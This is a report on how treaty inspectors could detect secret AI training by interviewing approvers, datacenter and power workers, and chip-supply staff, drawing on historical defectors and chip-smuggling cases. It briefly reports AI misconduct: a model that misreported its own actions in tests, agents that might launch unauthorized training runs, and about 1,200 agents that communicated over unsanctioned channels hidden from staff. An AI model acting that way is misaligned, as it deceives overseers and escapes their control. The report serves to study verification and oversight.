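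A leader who wants to keep control still has a reason to retain at least a few technical advisers. Davidson and colleagues warn that a coup leader who relies on deceptive AI might later lose power to it. GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its own actions in tests, so relying on a model like it would be risky. A leader who distrusts people more than machines might do so anyway.

A state can also design a project so that more people must agree to a training run. For a US project run directly by the government, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or block the training of new models. She also recommends that technical staff, as well as leaders, be able to trigger an emergency pause. She proposes this for safety, but it would also increase the number of people who know about each run. A government that planned to cheat on a treaty would have little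 reason to adopt it.

### Runs that nobody approved

AI agents might also start a training run without permission. Every approver could then truthfully deny knowing about the run, and interviewing them would mislead the inspector. Clymer and colleagues include unauthorized runs among the risks of automated research and recommend tools that detect agents misusing large amounts of computing power.

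The events at OpenAI make this less far-fetched. According to Not For Private Gain, a team there noticed in May 2026 that agents from supposedly separate environments were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but did not understand the significance. About 1,200 agents eventually used such unsanctioned channels. There is no public evidence that they started a training run, but they showed that agents can use a company's systems in unauthorised ways for weeks while staff see only fragments.

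Whether people would notice an unauthorised run depends on the size of the cluster. The draft treaty described earlier would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. An H100 chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that, so 1,000 chips would reach the limit in about 29 days. If the cluster had 2,000 chips, researchers would lose half their capacity for a month and would complain. The same run would use only 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster and could pass for routine experiments.

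Unauthorised runs also give a violator an excuse. A government caught with a prohibited model could claim that its AI agents had built it without being told to, and an inspector might be unable to prove otherwise. An agreement could make this excuse much less useful by holding a state responsible for every run on its chips, whether a person or an AI started it. Inspectors would then use interviews mainly to establish whether leaders had known about the run and failed to stop it.

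### Few, loyal and to blame

Leaders and approvers know the most about a violation, but they are unlikely to expose it. In the first section's example, each person had a 1% chance of revealing a secret, so a group of 29 had about a 25% chance of exposing it. Five people would each need a 5.6% chance of talking to reach the same 25%. People a government chose for their loyalty are more likely to have a chance below 1% than above 5%.

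They also have more to lose than their staff. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. An executive who expects a lawsuit will speak carefully, and an official who has approved a treaty violation has stronger reasons to stay silent, even if a signed statement would make lying riskier.

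Blame can also push people to talk. Someone who expects the project to fail, or expects colleagues to make them the scapegoat, may want to talk first. Senior people also fall out over power and money, and a government can't screen for quarrels that haven't happened yet.

### The defection of Hussein Kamel

Iraq in 1995 is a good test of how valuable such a person is. Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of President Saddam Hussein, had overseen Iraq's programmes for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles. Few officials could have known more or had closer ties to the regime. He fled to Jordan that August after a feud within the ruling family, and no inspector had recruited him.

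Inspectors from the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which had been dismantling Iraq's weapons since 1991, had already found that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. On 1 July 1995, five weeks before Kamel left, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme, but it still denied having put the agents into weapons.

Kamel's departure had its greatest effect before UNSCOM interviewed him. Iraq's leaders had to assume he would tell inspectors everything, so they invited UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, to Baghdad. They admitted that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and that in 1990 it had begun a crash effort to build a nuclear weapon. They also led inspectors to crates of documents on a chicken farm and blamed Kamel for hiding them. Ekéus interviewed Kamel in Amman two days later.

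A defector at this level can therefore be valuable even before he says anything, because the state doesn't know what he will reveal. This depends on the state still having records to hand over and on inspectors being able to check them. An AI project would probably leave records such as computer logs, purchase orders and saved copies of models.

Kamel himself told Ekéus that Iraq had destroyed all its prohibited weapons after the 1991 war but had kept blueprints and other technical material. Inspectors had reason to be careful, since he had helped deceive them for years and Iraq could not fully document the destruction. UNSCOM kept the interview confidential. In August 2002 US Vice President Dick Cheney cited the defection as evidence that inspections were unreliable, without mentioning Kamel's claim that the weapons were gone. *Newsweek* reported that claim in February 2003, shortly before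 the United States invaded Iraq. The US-led team that searched the country afterwards found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

By then Kamel was dead. He had returned to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised him a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days. An AI official thinking of defecting would have reason to fear the same fate, and would also struggle to convince inspectors that a prohibited project had ended. Inspectors can confirm that a secret model exists by finding it, but checking that the state has deleted every copy is much harder, because a copy fits on a few storage drives.

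## Who builds, runs and powers the datacenters?

Construction crews build the datacenters, technicians and engineers keep the equipment working, and power-plant and grid staff supply the electricity. These workers far outnumber the leaders who approve training runs, but most know much less about what the chips are for. Much of their work is physical, so it may outlast the research jobs that AI systems are taking over.

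### What the jobs are

Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin* lists electricians, plumbers, pipefitters, carpenters, ironworkers and concrete workers among the builders of Fairwater, the company's large AI datacenter in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Electricians are especially important. Their union estimates that electrical work can take up 45% to 70% of a datacenter's construction budget, TechSpot reports in *AI data centers are delaying Texas housing projects by hiring away electricians*. In Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses a very large campus, datacenter jobs can pay electricians $35 an hour, while one local firm can afford about $20.

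Some construction staff know about more of a project than their own trade. An Amazon Web Services job advertisement, *Project Engineer, Data Center Construction*, lists duties such as arranging badges for new contractors and monitoring deliveries of equipment that Amazon supplies. Someone in that job could tell an inspector which firms had entered the site and what equipment had arrived.

Once a site opens, it needs different people. *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026) describes the workforce at Oracle's sites. Technicians look after the servers, facilities engineers maintain the electrical and cooling systems, guards watch the site around the clock, and logistics staff receive shipments and order parts. A large cluster also has administrators, who manage the software that divides the chips among users. They can do most of their work from another building or city.

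Few of the people who build, run and power datacenters work for an AI developer. In Abilene, Crusoe develops the campus, Oracle operates it and OpenAI uses the chips. *At Amazon's biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI* (Weise and Metz) reports that Amazon is building a site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, and hired four general contractors to work on it at the same time. If a treaty let inspectors interview only the AI developer's employees, they would miss almost everyone on site.

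### How many people work at a large site

Fairwater has the most reliable figures because its first building is running. More than 3,000 people a day worked there at the peak of construction. Microsoft (2026) counted nearly 10,000 construction workers over two years, and nearly 550 full-time staff on site in June 2026. It expects about 800 when a second building opens.

For other sites, the permanent headcount is usually a forecast. The figures below for Abilene come from Oracle (2025) and Texas Public Radio's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026). Those for Hyperion, Meta's largest site, come from Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. For New Carlisle, the number of builders comes from Weise and Metz, and the number of promised jobs comes from Inside INdiana Business' *Officials celebrate collaboration to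 bring Amazon data center to Indiana*. The last two rows come from Skinner's *How many jobs do data centers create?* (2026).

| Site | Construction workers | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|
| Fairwater, Wisconsin (Microsoft) | Over 3,000 a day at peak | Nearly 550 in June 2026 |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | Over 6,400 a day in September 2025 | Forecast of 1,000 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | Forecast peak of 7,500 | Forecast of about 1,000 |
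| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | About 4,000 in a typical week of 2025 | Promise of at least 1,000 |
| El Paso, Texas (Meta) | Forecast peak of over 4,000 | Forecast of over 300 |
| Pecos, Texas (Microsoft) | Forecast peak of over 6,000 | Forecast of "hundreds" |

Forecasts of permanent staff vary widely even for a single site. For Abilene, the figure was 57 in a Gizmodo headline, about 300 according to a journalist who spoke to Texas Standard, and nearly 1,700 in Oracle's 2025 fact sheet. Oracle's figure included a nearby expansion. Bloomberg later reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped their plan to lease the expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). This may explain why Oracle now forecasts 1,000.

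Companies also have a reason to promise many jobs, since local governments offer tax breaks in return. Abilene gave the project an 85% reduction. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis* promised 500 jobs at xAI's Colossus datacenter. *Imported talent, local pollution*, from the critical newsletter oligarchwatch, could identify only 99 employees from LinkedIn profiles and other online sources. The true number is likely to be higher, because that method misses anyone without a public profile, which probably includes many guards and technicians.

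Contractors make the numbers even harder to interpret. Microsoft (2025) counted employees and contractors together in its earlier forecast of 500 staff for Fairwater, and its list of operating jobs includes security contractors. Microsoft's *Local benefits of AI infrastructure in Wisconsin* projects 5,970 continuing jobs for all of the state's datacenters, only 1,850 of them in-house. The rest are with direct and indirect suppliers, and many of those workers may never enter a datacenter. An inspector would therefore need the list of people with access badges as well as the payroll.

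New Carlisle gives a rough idea of how many workers a datacenter needs for its computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that in October 2026 the site had computing capacity equal to about 818,000 Nvidia H100 chips (H100-equivalents) and 1,037 megawatts of power for its computers. If Amazon has hired the 1,000 people it promised, that is about one person for every 800 H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would employ about 120 people. A real site of that size would probably need more, because some jobs don't shrink with the building. For example, keeping one guard at one gate around the clock takes about five people.

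### Why the hardware still needs hands

Chips and their memory fail, coolant leaks, and dust gets into optical cables. Repairs are often simple but have to be done by hand. A technician may have to unplug a transceiver, the small part that converts electrical signals into light, and push it back in.

The most detailed public data on such failures is in Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). A training run on 16,384 H100 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about 7.8 times a day. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would have about 47 a day, or one every half hour.

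Technicians would make fewer than 47 visits a day, though. Meta attributed about 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, which would be 37 a day on 100,000 chips, and some hardware faults disappear after a restart. Most of the other interruptions were software problems. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days, because software detected the other problems and restarted the run on working machines. Technicians could repair the broken machines later, several at a time.

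The calculation also leaves out some work. When a fan breaks in a server that has a spare, the failure doesn't interrupt anything, but someone still has to replace the fan. Pumps, transformers and backup generators need maintenance too.

Suppose all 37 hardware faults needed a repair and each repair took two hours. That would be 74 hours of work a day, or about nine eight-hour shifts. Allowing for weekends and holidays, about 15 technicians could do it. Even if repairs took twice as long, 30 would be enough. Most of the hundreds of people at a large site must therefore be doing something else, such as installing new equipment, maintaining the building or guarding it.

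Newer data on failures are scarce. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a three-month training job on 9,600 chips at the Chinese company spent 97% of its time on productive work. Meta reported more than 90% for Llama 3. These figures suggest that software has become better at recovering from failures, but they don't show that the hardware breaks less often.

Newer equipment also gives technicians more to maintain. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack that holds 72 chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as a typical rack in a non-AI datacenter. Fans can't remove that much heat, so liquid has to flow through metal plates attached to the chips.

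The strongest evidence that maintenance matters to a treaty is a September 2026 study by Teague and colleagues, who examined whether a state could carry out a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed capsules on the seabed. Power and cooling appeared manageable. The main obstacle was the constant hands-on maintenance that the network between the chips requires. They concluded that a state was comparatively unlikely to choose such a site. Nobody has attempted a run like this, so their conclusion rests on data from land and from much smaller underwater projects.

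### How far could a state cut the workforce?

Technicians can already do some of their troubleshooting remotely, according to CBS News, and AI systems could probably take over much of that work. Cluster administrators work almost entirely in software, so their jobs are about as exposed to automation as those of research engineers.

An operator can also leave broken machines in place and rely on spares. Microsoft tested this in Project Natick, which kept 864 servers in a sealed capsule off the Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. This may be partly because nobody was there to bump into equipment or pull out a cable, so repair staff seem to cause some of the failures they fix. But the capsule contained none of the graphics chips that developers use for AI training. Microsoft ended the project in 2024, and many observers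 suggested that the sealed hardware had been too difficult to service and upgrade.

The Llama 3 figures suggest how quickly an AI cluster might lose servers without repairs. In 54 days, Meta recorded 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their main memory. The cluster had 2,048 servers with eight chips each, and one dead chip can put a whole server out of use. If every fault had permanently disabled a different server, Meta would have lost 11% of them in that time. At that rate, about half the servers would have at least one such fault within a year. This estimate is pessimistic because some of the faults would clear after a restart. Even so, a state that wanted to use expensive chips for several years would have a strong reason to keep repairing them.

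Robots do only a little of this work so far. Novva, a datacenter company in Utah, has used four-legged robots to patrol its buildings and check equipment. Microsoft researchers have been developing robots that can handle and clean optical connectors, which would automate one of the most common repairs. There is no public record of a large AI site that runs without human technicians. Microsoft said in June that it and its contractors were still hiring at Fairwater, one of the newest sites. A state could design a new building around robots, but it would need people to repair them, at least at first.

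Replacing the workforce with more loyal people is easier than replacing it with machines. If all 120 people at the hypothetical site knew of a violation, and each had the 1% chance of talking used in the earlier examples, the chance of exposure would be about 70%. If more loyal staff each had a 0.1% chance, it would be about 11%. Compartmentalisation would keep most of the 120 from knowing.

Construction crews are harder to choose this carefully. Epoch AI points out that a one-gigawatt site can involve thousands of builders from several organisations, which makes it hard to vet them all. But the crews leave when the building is finished, often before most of the chips arrive. If a state converts a datacenter it built before the treaty, the original crew may have nothing suspicious to report.

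### Who supplies the electricity

Power companies often learn about a datacenter years before it opens. In Mason County, Kentucky, officials signed confidentiality agreements about a proposed project, but a regional power cooperative's records showed that a new customer wanted transmission upgrades for a "2.2 gigawatt data center load" by 2031 (Kainz 2025, *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*). The cooperative's planners knew the project's size, approximate location and schedule, even if they didn't know what the customer would do with the chips.

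Utilities also have to explain large increases in demand to people outside the company. American Electric Power told Indiana regulators that new datacenters and other large customers would raise peak demand on its system in the state from about 2.8 gigawatts in 2024 to more than 7 gigawatts by around 2030. Amazon's New Carlisle campus accounts for about half of the growth. Meta has agreed with the utility Entergy to fund seven new gas plants and three large batteries for its Hyperion datacenter. Planners, regulators, plant builders and control-room staff would know about a project of that size.

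Utility staff are less useful to an inspector when the government controls the grid. State-owned companies run almost all of China's grid, for example, so their staff ultimately answer to the government being inspected. They could still report a hidden cluster, but they would take a greater risk than an engineer at an independent utility.

A datacenter can also generate its own power. Oracle's planned campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, will run on gas turbines, independently of the local grid. Its campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use gas engines on site. Companies and governments have ordinary reasons to do this, since a grid connection can take years.

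On-site generation removes the grid operator as a witness but adds others. A large gas plant typically employs a few dozen people, specialist contractors overhaul its turbines, and a gas supplier knows how much fuel the site burns. A state could put its own people in all of these jobs, whereas a utility's staff would learn about a grid-connected site through their normal work.

### What these workers can observe

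A technician who can walk through the building can count racks. If each rack holds 72 chips, 100 racks hold 7,200. Logistics staff know how much equipment arrived and when, though the buyers know more about where it came from. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit datacenters, count the chips and install cameras to check that declared chips stay there. Technicians and guards could tell inspectors if someone had moved chips between visits or covered a camera.

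Power staff can estimate the size of a cluster without entering it. According to Teague and colleagues, 100,000 H100 chips need about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, once servers and network switches are included. A site whose computers draw 30 megawatts could therefore contain about 20,000 H100s. Under the assumptions used earlier for the draft treaty, those chips could reach the treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about a day and a half. The estimate depends on the type of chip, and an inspector would have to subtract the power used for cooling.

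An inspector can't tell from any of this what the chips are computing. A rack looks much the same whether it is training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions. Amazon vice president Prasad Kalyanaraman told Weise and Metz that the company expected to use the New Carlisle clusters for several purposes. Epoch AI notes that outsiders often don't know for sure who is using the chips in a finished datacenter.

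Power engineers may notice signs of an undeclared training run. In a large run, thousands of chips start and stop together, and Meta reported that this could change a datacenter's power use by tens of megawatts almost instantly. An engineer who saw such swings at a site that had declared only customer services would have reason to report them. Power use would be weak evidence by itself, because operators can smooth the swings with batteries or software for ordinary engineering reasons. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to tell what kind of work a chip is doing from its power use if a capable state were trying to mislead inspectors.

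Most datacenter staff know little about the jobs running on the chips, but cluster administrators can see which account started a job, how many chips it used and how long it ran. That is often enough to calculate whether the job could have exceeded a limit on computation. However, a state could automate the administrators' work more easily than almost any other work at the site, which would leave inspectors with fewer useful people to interview.

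### Why secrecy is a poor warning sign

Commercial datacenters are already very secretive, so workers might not notice if a project were unusually secretive. Kainz describes a Kentucky farmer, Timothy Grosser, who was offered $10 million for his land. The man who made the offer would not give his own name, the company's name or the purpose of the project. He asked Grosser to sign a confidentiality agreement, and Grosser refused.

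Kainz's review of more than 30 datacenter proposals in 14 US states found that in most cases local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. A study in Virginia found such agreements in 25 of 31 localities. It is therefore normal for an electrician not to know who will use a building, and this gives them no particular reason to suspect a treaty violation.

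These nondisclosure agreements cover officials and landowners. Construction firms may impose similar terms on their own workers, who could then be unsure whether they may speak to an inspector. A treaty would have to settle that question, because a worker who fears a lawsuit may withhold even information the agreement was never meant to cover.

The agreements don't always keep projects secret. In Pima County, Arizona, someone leaked a county memo that identified Amazon as the company behind a $3.6 billion proposal. Matt Heinz, an elected county supervisor, said he hadn't realised he was bound by an agreement until a spokesperson for the developer accused him of breaking it. Tucson's city council later voted the project down. Leaks like this are more likely where people can speak to a local newspaper and vote out the officials involved than in an authoritarian state.

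A large construction crew is also easy to notice. Goldman (2026) describes two caterers in rural Louisiana preparing over 1,600 tacos for the workers at Hyperion. Near New Carlisle, hotels filled up and traffic accidents increased. In Abilene, average rent rose by nearly 50% in a year, to almost $2,600 a month, and many residents blamed the datacenter. Inspectors could learn from neighbours that someone was building something very large, and then ask the builders how much power and cooling they had installed.

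That would help least with small sites. A site with 5,000 chips might need only about 8 megawatts, and its construction crew would be too small to fill the local hotels. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips rather than rely on finding secret datacenters, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many locations.

### Mordechai Vanunu and the plant at Dimona

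Mordechai Vanunu's case shows how much one technician can reveal. He worked at Israel's nuclear research centre near Dimona from 1976 to 1985, and later disclosed that an underground plant there separated plutonium for weapons. American teams had visited the centre several times in the 1960s without finding the plant, because Israel had hidden the entrances to the underground floors.

Vanunu had no say over Israel's nuclear policy, but he worked in the plant and knew how its equipment functioned. Before he left, he smuggled in a camera and took about 60 photographs. He gave them to *The Sunday Times* in London, which asked nuclear scientists to question him. They found his account credible, and the newspaper published it on 5 October 1986.

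Vanunu had promised to keep the work secret, and Israeli security officials had questioned him about his political activities while he still worked at the centre, but they did not remove him as soon as they could have. A state that vets its technicians can make the same mistake, particularly if someone's views change after years in the job.

His evidence was more reliable on what the plant did than on how much plutonium it had made. From the production rates he described, the scientists estimated that Israel had enough for 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most outsiders had assumed. Later estimates were lower, and many analysts now put the arsenal at around 90.

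A datacenter technician's photographs of racks and serial numbers could establish the size of a cluster quite accurately, but they probably wouldn't show its purpose. By contrast, in the Israeli nuclear plant that Mordechai Vanunu photographed, the pipes, control panels and glove boxes (sealed cabinets for handling dangerous material) were themselves evidence of weapons work. To prove that a cluster had trained a prohibited model, the technician would also need something like a job log, which most hardware staff have no reason to see.

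Vanunu also acted without protection. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome and abducted him on 30 September 1986, five days before the article appeared. An Israeli court convicted him of treason and espionage. He spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

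## Who buys the chips and pays for them?

Before technicians can install chips, someone has to order them, pay for them and get them delivered. A large order passes through several companies, and most of the people who handle it don't work for the AI developer. They learn little about what the chips do after installation, but they keep dated records of how many chips went where.

### From request to installation

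AI companies often use chips that another company bought. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing capacity they use and rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (those four and Meta) own over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. An inspector looking for purchase records would therefore usually start with a cloud company.

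Suppose a cloud company wants 40,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Epoch AI puts the price at just under $50,000 a chip, including network equipment, so the order would cost nearly $2 billion. A senior executive has to approve the spending. Procurement staff then negotiate the price and delivery dates with Nvidia's sales staff.

Nvidia designs its chips but doesn't make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce that memory. A server maker builds the chips into servers, and a freight company carries the servers to the datacenter, often across several borders. A lender may accept the chips as collateral for a loan, and auditors check that the buyer owns the equipment listed in its accounts.

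| Who | Usual employer | Records they would normally hold |
|---|---|---|
| Budget holder | Cloud company or AI developer | Approval, purpose and total cost |
| Procurement officer | Cloud company or AI developer | Order, delivery dates and site address |
| Sales staff | Chip designer | Customer's name, quantity and stated use |
| Production and shipping staff | Chip manufacturer | Number of chips made and where they went next |
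| Order and compliance staff | Server maker | Serial numbers, delivery address and checks on the customer |
| Freight and customs staff | Freight company, customs broker or government | Declared contents, weight and destination |
| Loan officer | Bank or investment fund | Collateral and source of payments |
| Auditor | Accounting firm | Invoices and evidence that the equipment exists |

The chip designer may not know exactly where its chips end up. Nvidia often sells to server makers and distributors, and records the revenue when it delivers to them. Large orders can get closer attention, though. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) mentions a broker, known as William, who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia staff had to visit to check that the equipment was properly installed.

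Some companies publish part of this information. When the cloud company CoreWeave prepared to sell shares to the public, it disclosed that it had ended 2024 with 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of datacenter capacity. The largest cloud companies disclose less, because they report total capital spending but not how much they spent on AI chips.

### Why outsiders are harder to silence

A government can vet the staff of a secret project, pay them well and threaten them with prison. It has much less power over a sales manager in California or a loan officer in London, because it didn't choose them and they answer to their own employers, regulators and courts. A contract can require a supplier to keep an order confidential, but a court or regulator can usually still demand the documents.

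A violator buying chips also has to decide what to tell the supplier. A supplier who knows the truth becomes an accomplice. To hide the truth, the violator has to invent a customer or a purpose, and that false story stays in the supplier's files, where an inspector can compare it with shipping and bank records.

Buying from domestic suppliers is one way to avoid this. According to Epoch AI, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia by April 2026 as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least when measured by rated performance and excluding smuggled chips. China's largest banks are state-owned. The Chinese government could order chips from a Chinese company, pay through a Chinese bank and ship them with a Chinese freight firm, and everyone involved would be subject to China's secrecy laws. Foreign records would show at most the machines and materials used to make the chips.

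The United States would find this harder, even though its companies design most of the world's AI chips. It could classify a contract and have a trusted American firm assemble the servers, but TSMC would normally still make the processors. TSMC's staff in Taiwan would know how many they had shipped, even if they didn't know the final customer.

Either government could also avoid buying anything. Wasil and colleagues list using older chips and making chips locally as ways to evade customs checks. A state could take over chips that a domestic cloud company had bought legally years earlier. The purchase records would still help, because an inspector could ask to see those chips and find them missing.

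### Iraq's growth medium

Supplier records helped expose Iraq's biological weapons programme in the 1990s. Iraq had admitted to some military biological research but denied producing weapons. It didn't give the UN inspectors (UNSCOM) a full account of its imports, so they asked the supplying countries for sales information. The sales included growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria.

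In the late 1980s Iraq imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, which hospitals use to diagnose infections. Iraqi hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year, so the imports would have met their needs for about two centuries, but the medium keeps for only a few years. Iraq also bought it in large drums, while hospitals normally buy small containers because the medium spoils after opening.

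Iraq claimed that it had sent much of the growth medium to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed it after the 1991 war. UNSCOM could not account for about 17 tonnes. In April 1995 it told the UN Security Council that there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the missing medium to make biological weapons. Within three months, Iraq admitted for the first time that it had run a biological weapons programme.

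The sellers' invoices were useful to UNSCOM even if the sellers didn't know what Iraq was doing. The invoices gave the quantity, date and type of packaging, which UNSCOM could compare with what hospitals normally use. But they couldn't show that Iraq had put the bacteria into weapons, which became known only after Hussein Kamel defected.

Chips are harder to judge in this way because nobody knows how many a country needs. A cloud company can always say that it expects more customers. An agreement could require each state to declare its chips, which would give the inspecting body a figure to compare with sales. If suppliers had sold a country 500,000 chips and it had declared 400,000, the inspecting body could ask where the other 100,000 were.

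### How much of the chip stock can be traced?

Koopmanschap and Barten tried a similar subtraction for the whole world. In figures from Epoch AI, they found a named owner for 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese buyers and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving "on the order of a million chips" unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

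Koopmanschap and Barten give their total in chips, but it matches Epoch AI's estimate in H100-equivalents, so the unit needs correcting. Epoch AI estimates that Google has around 5 million H100-equivalents, or 25% of the world's total, which implies a world total of about 20 million. The number of physical chips is different because a newer chip can do the work of several H100s. One of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

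"Traced" also overstates the method's precision, because nobody followed individual chips to their owners. Epoch AI estimates how many chips the vendors sold, largely from their revenue, and then divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia has said that its few largest customers bring in about half of its datacenter revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each one's share. Epoch AI combines these figures with the customers' capital spending and runs simulations to show the uncertainty. This gives a reasonable estimate of how many chips Microsoft owns, but not of where they are.

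A chip's location matters more to an inspector than its owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that an Epoch AI survey, which covered only large sites, had identified the facilities that house 15% of the chip stock. A state could therefore build a hidden cluster from chips whose owner is known. Koopmanschap and Barten's upper limit holds only if inspectors also check that known owners still have their chips at declared sites.

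The estimate is also sensitive to small mistakes. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". The mistake had inflated the world total by 5%, or about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is as large as the upper limit. Even a 1% error would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for two very large clusters.

In any case, a million H100-equivalents would be a huge amount to leave unexplained. Under the assumptions used earlier, that many chips could reach the draft treaty's limit in about 42 minutes.

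Most of the unnamed owners probably have nothing to hide. They include dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, and national laboratories. Under a treaty, they could declare the chips they own. Inspectors could compare the declarations with the manufacturers' production records, which would be far better evidence than revenue estimates. This comparison is feasible because so few factories make advanced chips. It would work less well for chips made before the agreement, whose records may be incomplete.

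### What smuggling cases reveal

American export controls on AI chips give some idea of how well these records expose cheating. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. They had to get the chips past sellers, shippers and banks, as a state breaking a treaty would.

The largest prosecution concerns the server maker Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang Chang; and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed they were for its own use. A logistics firm then allegedly repackaged servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Servers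 worth at least $510 million went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

Prosecutors valued the servers at $2.5 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that this sum bought about 80,000 chips. The number that reached China is less certain, and Epoch AI's model allows for as few as half of them.

As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang worked to remove the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. False leases made it appear that the customer had enough datacenter space for the servers it was buying.

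The defendants also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers. Before a visit by Commerce Department officials, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove and attach serial-number labels. The Justice Department didn't say in its announcement what first alerted investigators.

Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts. The scheme began around October 2023, according to the indictment cited in The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, so it ran for about two years. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Liaw pleaded not guilty, with his trial set for 2 November 2026, and that Chang remained a fugitive. Supermicro, which prosecutors have not charged, says the three men deceived it.

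If the allegations are true, the compliance staff did what an inspector would want, but a board member had enough influence to bypass them. The staff would have been more useful to an inspector if they could have reported the holds to someone outside the company.

A smaller case in Texas is easier to assess because the main defendant, Alan Hao Hsu, has admitted his guilt. He and his company, Hao Global, exported or tried to export H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They falsified the shipping papers and received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China.

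Hao Global was an unlikely customer for so many chips. Hsu founded it in 2014, but it was inactive until October 2024, when it began buying from a supplier in North Carolina, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. It operated from a vacant office suite with a fake address. US attorney Nicholas Ganjei said it had virtually no assets, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Some shipping papers described the chips as adapter modules and adapter cards.

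The supplier knew the customer's name, the bank could see where the money came from, and the freight company had the false description of the goods. Any one of these might have seemed innocent by itself, but together they would have looked very suspicious. The scheme still lasted about seven months.

Epoch AI lists 1,776 chips in this case that investigators believe reached China. Hao Global paid its supplier $53 million, which fits that count at about $30,000 a chip. Under the same assumptions as before, 1,776 chips could reach the draft treaty's limit in about 16 days. Any global estimate would be too imprecise to show a batch this small, so only records of individual sales could reveal it.

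Comparing two sets of records can uncover a problem without an insider's help. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large would justify questioning the exporters.

Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the roughly 50,000 missing chips went to China.

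Even purchases by a government's own institutions can be traced. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought within larger contracts. Selling such chips isn't illegal in China, so these buyers had less reason to hide their purchases than a project breaking a treaty would.

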